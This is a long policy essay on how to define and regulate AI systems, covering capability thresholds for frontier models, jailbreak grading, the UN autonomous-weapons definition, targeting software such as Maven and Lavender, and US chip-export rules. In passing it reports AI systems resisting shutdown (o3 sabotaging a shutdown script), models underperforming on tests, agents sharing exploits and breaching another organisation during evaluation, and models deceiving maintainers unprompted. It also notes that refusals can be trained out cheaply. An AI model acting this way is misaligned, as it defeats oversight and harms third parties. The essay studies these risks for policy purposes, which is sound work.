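Intruders and defenders both need to find flaws and write exploits, so a capability test cannot be used to distinguish them. Executive Order 14409 reflects this by treating covered frontier models as a security concern while also directing the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them where appropriate. A ban at the same threshold would take these models away from those defenders, while foreign intelligence services could keep using their own.

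Test designers can give more weight to skills that attackers need more than defenders do. Anthropic's safeguards treat a search for flaws as ambiguous and a request to build a chain of exploits as harmful. A threshold based on complete attacks would cover fewer useful models than one based on finding flaws. It would only partly separate attackers from defenders, because companies hire specialists to attack their own networks from start to finish.

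The overlap is worse for the other three test cases. Sports cameras also track moving objects, drug companies also need to predict toxicity, and banks' fraud detection sorts people by patterns in data, as targeting software does. Capability is a useful dividing line only where the ability is both rare and dangerous in itself. Of these four systems, the language model fits that description best.

### What a failed test proves

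Success on a realistic test is strong evidence of ability. Failure is much weaker evidence of safety, even before considering whether the testers were any good. Suppose a model fails all of n independent attempts at an attack. The highest success rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a model fails every test attempt at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26% after 10 attempts, or about 1% after 300, at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no successes therefore mainly gives reassurance about attackers who will try much less often than the testers did.

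Attackers may have better tools or more patience than testers. The UK institute found that giving models 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their results on its 32-step range by up to 59%. A reviewer with 30 days cannot try everything that thousands of users will try over the following year. Models may also do worse when they recognise a test, or when their developer has trained them to do badly on it.

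The June episode had the opposite problem. The model succeeded, but this proved little because the task was too easy. Testers can guard against this by running weaker models on the same task for comparison, which Anthropic did only after the government had acted.

Its proposal for grading jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, builds the comparison in. It has four criteria:

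- how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily somebody could learn the technique.

The comparison with existing tools would have given the Amazon finding a low score. A jailbreak also scores lower once rival models can do the same thing, even if hospitals are no better defended. A definition based on "state-of-the-art" capability has the same weakness, because a model could drop out of the category when a better one appeared, as it could under China's ranking.

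### Results arrive after training

By the time a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is ready for a full evaluation, its developer has spent well over $100 million on it and has customers waiting. Under the framework, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, which makes the test even later. Later testing evaluates something closer to the final product but leaves less time to change it.

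Some of the danger comes before release. The breach of Hugging Face grew out of OpenAI's evaluation of an unreleased model. Nolan reports that agents struggling with their security tasks began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository, and eventually shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A thief could also steal the weights before any review. A rule that applies only at release would cover neither case. The limit on staff access during the review suggests that officials have thought about this, but it lasts only 30 days. Developers can test intermediate versions during training and set alert levels well below the real threshold, though neither helps much if an ability appears suddenly.

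Open-weight models most need testing before release, but the American framework excludes them, apparently even when they are as capable as the closed models it covers. It would not have covered GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that could build complete attacks by September, and the model's developer would have had little reason to volunteer.

### The model, or the model with its safeguards?

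Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which makes them a good case for working out what a capability rule should measure. A test with the safeguards off would put both above the line. A test of the products as sold might put Fable below it, because its safeguards block most cybersecurity requests.

The government did not settle on either answer. Its first letter treated the two versions alike. Its second allowed access to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, while the safer version stayed off the market. That makes sense only because officials knew who would be using Mythos, and by then they were regulating who could use a model more than what it could do.

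Judging the product means judging its classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic trained a new one that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Even an accurate classifier can block many harmless requests when malicious ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and the classifier blocks 99% of those and 2% of the rest. It would block 99 malicious requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead, so the burden on each honest user is small, whereas the June letter took the model away from every user.

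No company has made a model that nobody can jailbreak, and Anthropic says making one is probably impossible. When Anthropic published its June statement, testers had found narrow jailbreaks of Fable, which unlock one behaviour each, but no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of behaviours. If 1% of attempts got through, a persistent attacker would probably succeed within a few hundred tries, but a company that runs the model on its own computers can notice those tries and close the account.

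That protection disappears once somebody steals or publishes the weights. The classifiers are separate programs that a thief can leave out, and further training can remove the model's own refusals for a few thousand dollars. A sound rule would therefore use both measurements. The underlying model's ability should determine how well the developer has to guard the weights and whether it may publish them, and the ability that remains with the safeguards on should determine who may use the service.

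### Secret thresholds and public ones

If a company cannot read a threshold, it cannot show that officials applied it wrongly, and its customers cannot plan. In a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with its lawsuit, Legion said that the government could suspend a model it depends on at a moment's notice "under criteria I cannot read". Secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Some smaller laboratories told Nolan they feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

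The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. If they become public, they end up in training data, and later models may score well from memory. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could train its model to fail those tasks but few others. An enemy might also learn from detailed tests which attacks the NSA fears most.

Keeping the tests secret doesn't justify hiding the rest of the process. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes that officials keep their attack benchmarks classified but publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they face a review. The government could also publish who decides, how long the decision takes and how to appeal. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress and co-sponsor of a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work, where the public can question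 it. Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

### Capability written into statute

One bill would put the threshold in the law itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it so that they did. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

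The bill also prohibits systems with listed "precursor" traits, to stop developers before they reach superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that the ban would cover programs that can subvert shutdown commands.

In November the magazine *Reason* charged that the bill would criminalise today's AI, and the wording partly supports the charge. The summary does not say whether "human" performance means that of an average person or of the best expert in each field. If it means an average person, the ban might already apply to current models, which beat most people at programming, mathematics and translation. The wording on resisting shutdown might also cover current models. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown, and a court would have to decide whether that rate amounts to a capability.

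The sponsors largely intend the bill to catch systems close to today's. Sanders argues that company leaders admit they don't fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control, and the bill followed the summer's disclosures that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. If superintelligence could do irreversible harm, a line drawn only after somebody has demonstrated it comes too late. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so lesser abilities have to serve as the warning.

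That is a good argument for using precursor traits to trigger an inspection or a temporary pause, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because a product's legality would then depend on a vague phrase. *Reason* reports that in November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. To enforce that ban, inspectors would have to find out what a laboratory was doing with its models, which may be easier than deciding whether a model is as capable as a person.

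## The system's role in the use of force

Governments can also classify software by what it does in an attack. Under this test, a program counts as part of a weapon if it finds targets, chooses among them or directs force at them. A drone's guidance network with ten million parameters can meet that definition even when a language model with a trillion does not.

A definition based on functions tends to stay useful longer than a numerical threshold. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships against missiles since 1980. During an engagement, it searches for targets, tracks them, evaluates threats and fires without operator input. One definition can cover both the Phalanx and the newest AI-guided drone, although their computers have almost nothing in common.

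There is also a legal reason to single out the choice of target. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. An officer who picks out a truck can check it before firing, but one who sends a drone to find trucks of a certain type doesn't know at launch which truck it will hit. The ICRC suggests that commanders must finish verifying before they launch. Sari, a professor of international law, argues that they cannot finish by then, because the duty applies to the actual object attacked and lasts until the system has found that object.

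### The wording agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its group of governmental experts adopted a report that characterises a "lethal autonomous weapon system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a blog post also by Sari, quotes the adopted wording. The table compares that wording with the draft from nine months earlier, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

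| Element | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| Functions | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Result | not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
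| Human role | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" may considerably widen what the text covers. Under the old phrase, a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, which isn't part of the weapon because the battery can fire without the data. But in a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. These parts operate together for a few minutes and then separate. The group's Dutch chair said the new phrase means the same as the old one and avoids terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this, and his reading better fits the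 ordinary meaning of the words. If he is right, it won't always be possible to tell in advance which equipment belongs to an autonomous weapon.

Shortly before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair said for the record that the test is what a system can do, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair added that the group had considered and declined proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. An army therefore can't exempt a drone that has an autonomous mode by promising that pilots will always choose the targets. But an outsider would still have to find out what the drone's software can do, and its owner can change that with an update.

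### Does the weapon have to kill?

The December draft used the word "lethal" in the system's name, but its characterisation still covered a system that an army used only to injure people or destroy objects. The September text moved loss of life into the main sentence. By the chair's account, the words about capability also apply to loss of life, so a drone that can kill is covered even on a mission against an unattended radar.

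So "lethal" excludes only the few weapons that can't kill anyone. The limit is still odd for this treaty, whose 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind. An autonomous weapon that could only maim would fall outside the new text, though the law of war counts injuring people as violence.

### Identify, select and engage

For part of the negotiations, the chair's text mentioned only selecting and engaging targets. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes "identify" as one of the most debated words at the September 2025 session. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the chair restored the word in December. Adding a verb with "and" can narrow the text, because a system must then perform every listed function to be covered. For example, a text that includes "identify" might not cover a sea mine that explodes when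 anything touches it, because the mine engages a target but hardly identifies one.

"Select" is the hardest of the three verbs to apply, because armies choose targets in many steps. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff list possible targets, check the intelligence, decide whether each target is lawful and rank the ones that remain. Before firing, the attacking unit must confirm that it has found the right object. An autonomous weapon usually does only the last part, matching what its sensors detect against a description people gave it. Sari concludes that selection is never fully automatic, and that a definition should focus on how operator and machine divide the work.

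The chair's statement partly does this. If people choose a category, such as tanks in a certain valley, and the system decides which tanks to attack, the text covers the system. If people have already chosen "a specific group of targets", such as a column of six tanks seen on a road, the text does not cover it. The chair had proposed the word "specific" only in August, and one delegation said in a United Nations session on 31 August that the word might make the phrase more precise. The phrase still leaves a gap, because a commander could name an entire enemy brigade as the group, and the weapon would then choose among hundreds of vehicles spread over many kilometres.

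### When does a person intervene?

Suppose a drone finds a vehicle and alerts its operator before attacking. If it can't fire until the operator approves, a person has to intervene, so the text doesn't cover the drone. If it fires after ten seconds unless the operator objects, the text covers it, however closely the operator is watching, because it can complete the attack without intervention. Because the text emphasizes capability, it should also cover a drone that offers both settings.

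The September wording is less clear than the December draft about what kind of intervention counts. The draft required a person to intervene in identifying, selecting or engaging the target. The September wording refers only to intervention by someone "operating the system". A government might argue that an operator who steers a drone to its search area has intervened, even if the machine does everything after that.

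### Two more years of talks

The September report has no legal force, and the group weakened it in the final days. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the group removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable and explainable, among other things. The article names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The chair had already cut a paragraph on manufacture, and Austria expressed regret about this at the 3 September session, as transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The remaining text is mostly about how armies use these weapons, and much less about what companies may build.

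By then 76 states wanted to negotiate binding rules, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties. At a preparatory meeting that month, Russia's delegate said that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the characterisation was only descriptive, and opposed using the group's work as a step towards a treaty.

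The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ran a day over, into Saturday 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations, but the conference decided by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that campaigners also blamed the United States. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

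### The American directive and the Red Cross

The United States has its own rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Sari's August 2026 paper cites the January 2023 version, which counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This definition resembles the UN exception for specific groups, but it depends on what the weapon is intended to do, whereas the UN text depends on what it can do. A drone with an unused autonomous mode might therefore count as semi-autonomous under the US directive but fully autonomous under the UN text.

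The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the directive calls for a new review after a substantial change without defining "substantial". An army may retrain a drone's vision network every few weeks, so the definition could determine whether anyone reviews the version it flies.

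The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would add a test based on the target. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the draft characterisation but asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target description represents people. It also proposes restricting the remaining systems to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These objects stay military, but a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target then and an ordinary bus by the afternoon, and a machine using the morning's description would not detect the change. A person's status can change too, because soldiers can surrender or be wounded, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine that targets people would not create a serious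 risk of unlawful killing.

The expert group adopted neither proposal. Both have the advantage that a list of permitted targets is easier to write down than a degree of human control. But changing the settings could switch a detector that recognises both people and tanks, like the Ukrainian one that ZIR sells, from permitted to forbidden targets.

### Mines, heat-seeking missiles and the Harpy

Critics have long complained that definitions like the American one would also cover old, familiar weapons. The September text handles some of these weapons better than others.

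Many naval mines lie on the seabed and detect a ship by its engine noise or magnetic field, and some explode only when the signal matches a certain type of ship. Such a mine detects, selects and attacks a target without human involvement, and it can kill a crew, so the UN text, read literally, covers it. Directive 3000.09 avoids the problem by excluding mines by name. The December draft allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later, and states that rely on mines will probably ask for them to be excluded.

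Heat-seeking missiles are usually easier to classify, because the pilot points the missile at one aircraft and waits for it to lock on before firing. The pilot has chosen the target, and the missile only follows it. But some missiles lock on after launch. If the pilot fires one at a formation already seen on radar, the text does not cover the missile, because the formation is a specific group. If the pilot fires it into an area to hit whatever is flying there, the missile selects the target. The same missile can be used either way, so emphasizing capability could extend the text to weapons that air forces have used for decades.

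The clearest case is the Harpy, an Israeli drone in service since the late 1980s. It circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the transmitter. Its operators specify the kind of signal, but nobody picks the individual radar. The Harpy meets both the UN and the American definitions without any modern AI. The ICRC's restriction on targets would still allow it, because an air-defence radar is military by nature, though the radar's crew may die in the attack.

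These results are reasonable if the aim is to control weapons that choose their own targets. They are less useful to a legislator concerned with AI specifically, because they include a simple signal detector and leave out some of the most influential military AI.

### Software that recommends targets

Much of that influential software does not fire weapons. It provides what military lawyers call decision support, which means that it analyses information and suggests an action, and a person decides. The American programme Maven applies image recognition to drone video and satellite pictures, and marks objects for analysts to examine. Israel's Gospel, also known as Habsora, reportedly cross-checks sources, for example to see whether a suspect's phone is at a particular address. Sari distinguishes such tools from autonomous weapons because at least one human decision separates their output from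 the use of force. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, likewise concluded that the UN group's draft characterisation would not cover them, though some participants argued that the group's mandate did.

This boundary depends on a human actually making the decision. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for *+972 Magazine*, cited Israeli intelligence officers who said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 people and that a sample had shown errors in about 10% of cases. They also said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli army denied that it worked this way, saying that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and the army has an interest in protecting its reputation, so outsiders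 can't settle which account describes normal practice.

The same problem arose in 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. A version of Maven built by Palantir helped American forces hit over 1,000 targets in a day. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing American officials, that blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had published no findings by late November. *Outlook India*'s *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's position that no evidence shows a fault in its software. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any part, but that a human makes the final decision.

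All of these accounts could be true. Software can process an old record exactly as its makers intended and still present a school as a military building. An officer can then approve the strike because the system has always seemed reliable. To the people at the target, it may matter little whether the software counts as a weapon or an adviser. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't necessarily mean haste, since staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war and many teams can work in parallel. Without the Pentagon's findings, it is unclear how much the software contributed to the strike.

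### How much a human check adds

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers reject 80 of the wrong targets and none of the right ones, they approve 920, about 2% of them wrong. If they reject only 10 of the wrong targets, they approve 990, about 9% of them wrong. An autonomous weapon that attacked every target on the list would be wrong 10% of the time. Human review in the second case barely lowers the error rate, but the law still treats the reviewed system and the autonomous weapon as different kinds of thing.

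Experiments suggest that people often check a machine's recommendations poorly. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people judge from briefly shown images whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, then told them a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their decision in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell. The participants were civilians in a simulation with no lives at stake, so trained officers might do better.

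Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a computer or a person. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on a new targeting tool could therefore give an officer just enough knowledge to rely on it too much.

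Real crews have also trusted a machine's label too readily with much older technology that did not rely on machine learning. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, fired, and killed both airmen. The system had classified the jet using fixed rules about speed and flight path.

The December draft asked states to limit automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice too easily) "as much as possible". An army could measure this bias by planting known false targets in exercises and counting how many its officers reject. If they reject 80%, the tool works as an adviser in practice. If they reject only 10%, the army should hold the tool to the standard it would set for an autonomous weapon.

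### Does targeting software need legal review?

States disagree on whether the duty to review new weapons, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, extends to decision support. Australian and Danish guidance counts equipment as part of a weapon system if the weapon needs it to function as intended. A bomb works without Lavender, so Lavender would not qualify. Buchan, however, counts such software as a means of warfare, which would bring it under the duty. On that reading, an ally of the United States might have to review a program that American lawyers would not have to review.

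Under the September text, targeting software and a missile launcher may both be parts of an autonomous weapon if they "operate together" and could complete an attack without a person. Sari warns that equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might then need review simply because it can feed into such a system. An army could avoid this by building the connection so that nothing fires until a person approves.

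The case for reviewing targeting software, whether or not it counts as a weapon, is that its errors determine who dies and that a reviewer can attach conditions without blocking it. For Maven, these might include a maximum age for the images behind a recommendation, which would address one of the alleged causes of the Minab strike. The case against is that almost everything at a headquarters contributes to attacks, including maps, radios and weather forecasts, and lawyers can't review it all. A sensible limit would be to review only software whose output singles out a particular person, building or vehicle to attack. That would cover Lavender and Gospel, and Maven when staff use it to nominate targets, but not weather forecasts.

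### Two criteria that disregard the human check

Simmons-Edler and colleagues avoid the argument about autonomy by proposing extra oversight for military systems that meet two criteria. The system must depend on machine learning that brings its own risks, and that component must help to decide or advise on lethal force, whether or not a person checks it. They distrust labels such as "human in the loop" because one drone may switch between modes during a mission and people often defer to poor advice when time is short. Their examples of systems already in use include Maven and Lavender. The criteria give quite different results from the official definitions.

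| System | UN text, September 2026 | Autonomous under Directive 3000.09 | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine that recognises a type of ship | probably covered | excluded by name | not covered without machine learning |
| Heat-seeking missile locked on before launch | not covered | no | not covered without machine learning |
| Harpy | covered | yes | not covered |
| Drone that can only follow a vehicle its pilot has marked | not covered | no | probably covered |
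| Lavender, if officers must approve each target | not covered | no | covered |

The second criterion is very broad. An army might use a neural network to translate intercepted calls, and a mistranslated sentence could lead to a strike. The translation program needs machine learning, can fail on an unfamiliar dialect and arguably advises on lethal force. So does a program that warns pilots away from hospitals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' list of examples includes Defense Llama, a language model whose uses range from targeting to summarising reports. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes AI that only draws a human operator's attention to objects in view as assistance. Such AI would meet both criteria if it were used in a gunsight.

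How serious this is depends on what the rule requires. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want tests in unfamiliar conditions, audits of failures and monitoring after deployment. Those requirements are tolerable, and probably worthwhile, for a translation program that helps to choose targets. They propose outright bans only for narrower uses, such as AI that decides whether to launch nuclear weapons or gives battlefield orders to soldiers. A government that banned everything meeting the two criteria would lose a good deal of software that makes attacks more accurate. Limiting the second criterion to programs that single out a target would remove most of the excess coverage, but the rule would then miss the translation program.

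The first criterion is too narrow. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado would not meet it, and neither would a crude autonomous drone programmed to attack any heat source. The criterion suits a rule about failures specific to machine learning, but a state could avoid such a rule by fielding a simpler, less accurate weapon.

### Attacks that no army carries out

None of these definitions covers most of the harm civilians could do with AI. The UN text belongs to a treaty on armed conflict, and the final report narrowed its subject from international law in general to the law of war. The text would not apply to a police force that flew armed drones over a demonstration, a use the ICRC fears. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' criteria are for military systems, and Directive 3000.09 binds only the American military and excludes its cyber tools.

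AI models can already choose targets outside any war. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, models deceived real software maintainers whom nobody had told them to approach. In this respect they behaved more like an autonomous weapon than Lavender does, because no person approved their targets as an officer does with Lavender's. They still fall outside the definitions, because they carried no weapon and killed no one. A language model that a criminal used to break into a hospital's network would fall outside them for similar reasons, even if patients died because the hospital's equipment failed.

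The design model is further away still, since it doesn't find, select or attack anybody.

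## Purpose, user and access as dividing lines

Some laws and contracts regulate a system's users instead of its technical properties. They test the user's purpose, the user's identity, or how the user gets access to the system. These tests are easy to confuse, but their results can conflict. A Chinese weather service that rents American chips has a harmless purpose but may fail a test based on nationality, which an American fraudster would pass. Either of them might use a model on the developer's computers, where the developer can cut them off, or download a copy and run it on their own.

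### A general-purpose criterion for AI

An AI version of the Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion might treat a weapon-capable system as a prohibited weapon unless its holder develops, keeps and uses it for permitted purposes, and its type and quantity fit those purposes. The rule would not need a compute threshold or updating.

Drafters of an AI treaty would first have difficulty listing the permitted purposes. States were willing to give up chemical weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's list excludes nearly all use in fighting. Most armies want AI, so a treaty that states would sign would have to permit much military use, and applying the purpose test would then require settling disputes about which attacks are lawful.

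The clause about types and quantities is even harder to adapt. It works for chemicals because a tank of nerve agent is evidence of intent. The number of copies of a language model doesn't distinguish a bank from a thief, since each needs only one and can make more for free. The amount of computation is no better as evidence, because a defender, who has to find every serious flaw in a program, may well use more than an intruder, who needs only one.

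Type can serve as a dividing line for AI in a few cases, such as a detector trained to find the radars on American destroyers. But a bank and a thief can use the same type of language model.

Permission might be a better counterpart for cyberattacks. The consent of the network's owner separates a hired specialist's test attack from a crime. A rule could therefore require a user who requests a working attack to show that the target's owner agreed. This would be a fair test of purpose, but only someone who can see the requests can apply it. For the design model, the nearest evidence of purpose is the substance that somebody makes, which the convention already covers.

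### The EU's military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act also uses a purpose test, but with the opposite effect, because a military purpose removes duties. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that companies sell or governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble adds that international law is the better framework for lethal force.

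The word "exclusively" determines what happens when one product serves two markets. Recital 24, part of the preamble, covers the combinations. The following examples apply them to a company that makes an image detector.

| What happens | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells the detector only to armies | No |
| It sells the same detector to armies and to border police | Yes, and the company must comply |
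| It sells a civilian detector, which an army then puts on a drone | Not to the army's use |
| An army lends its military detector to the police | Yes, to the police use |

The exclusion is harder to apply to general-purpose models because it mentions AI systems, while the Act's duties on the most capable models apply to the models themselves. A developer that sells one model to both hospitals and a defence ministry clearly still has those duties. It is less certain whether the duties apply to a version made only for the ministry.

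The exclusion makes sense as a way of dividing powers between Brussels and national governments, but it gives odd results as a guide to danger. The drone network and the targeting software, the two test cases built for fighting, fall outside the Act, while a program that sorts job applications has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The exclusion would matter less if other binding rules covered military AI, but the talks in Geneva have not produced any.

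### End-use and end-user controls

Export law has been used to sort buyers for longer than any other kind of law. Its main lists describe items by their technical properties, but the United States and the EU add rules for unlisted items, or for listed items going to destinations where they would normally need no licence. These rules can depend on what the buyer will do with the item (end-use controls) or on who the buyer is (end-user controls).

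The American rules are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter needs a licence for otherwise unrestricted goods if it knows that the buyer will use them in certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the licence requirement by refusing to ask. Other sections cover military buyers in particular countries, and the Entity List names companies and institutions that need special permission for most American goods.

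Under Article 4 of EU Regulation 2021/821, an exporter needs authorisation for an item that is not on the EU's control list if the authorities say it may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation. Article 5 applies the same approach to surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An unlisted camera module could therefore be exported to a film studio without authorisation, but would need it if the buyer were an arms factory in an embargoed country and the authorities had stepped in.

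The US government publishes a list of warning signs to help sellers recognise false customers. They include a buyer whose business doesn't fit the product, a buyer who declines installation and training, and a shipping agent named as the final destination. Software sold by download produces few of these signs, because nothing is shipped and the buyer can often install it without help.

### The chip rule of November 2026

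In November 2026 a US Commerce Department rule applied these methods to rented computing power. The department's earlier controls restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre in a third country. The department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to close that route (BIS, 2026).

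A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide applications case by case. Sellers and data centres must check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

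According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. It also covers data centres that take on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face possible export restrictions.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that work as one. The unit multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. With 16-bit numbers, the limit comes to

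12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10¹⁷

or about 750 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ each. Running at 40% of that speed for a year, they would perform

0.4 × (7.5 × 10¹⁷) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

This is just under the EU's threshold for the most capable models and about a tenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The limit leaves room for ordinary research. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2024 that several American universities had announced holdings of 100 to 300 Nvidia H100 chips, which are about this fast. But the rule can slow only the training of large models, because the same 750 chips could train the drone's detector, which takes 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, in nine seconds.

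A customer could also rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at each. They could easily run many copies of a finished model this way, though training one large model would be awkward because it requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

The rule also contains a purpose test. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a customer, so a Chinese shopping site can still rent chips to rank its products. The Department of Commerce is concerned that customers will use large amounts of computing power to develop weapons, spy on networks or spread disinformation, and it considers that recommender systems "do not pose the same national security threat".

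Exempting recommenders spares a large civilian industry, but they can run on the same chips as language models, so a company could rent a cluster for a recommender and secretly train a language model instead. That would break the rule, but a data centre operator who monitors only how busy the machines are might not notice.

A company's headquarters is much easier to identify than its intentions, but it is a crude test of danger. It covers a Chinese drug company looking for a cancer treatment, and it would not cover a criminal gang in an allied country. The test makes more sense if the fear is that a rival state will build up its military power, since a government can direct the companies on its territory. It therefore suits export control better than it would suit a law against misuse in general.

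Another part of the rule depends on location. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, because the department sees an unusually high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An honest Brazilian hospital network must wait for a licence because other buyers in Brazil might pass chips on.

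### Hosted models, installed copies and published weights

How much a supplier can control depends on where the model runs. If the developer hosts it, customers send requests over the internet and never hold the weights. The developer can check who they are, refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. It can also improve its safeguards for every customer at once. China's draft export rules exempt this kind of access, but the American letter to Anthropic in June 2026 required a licence for it.

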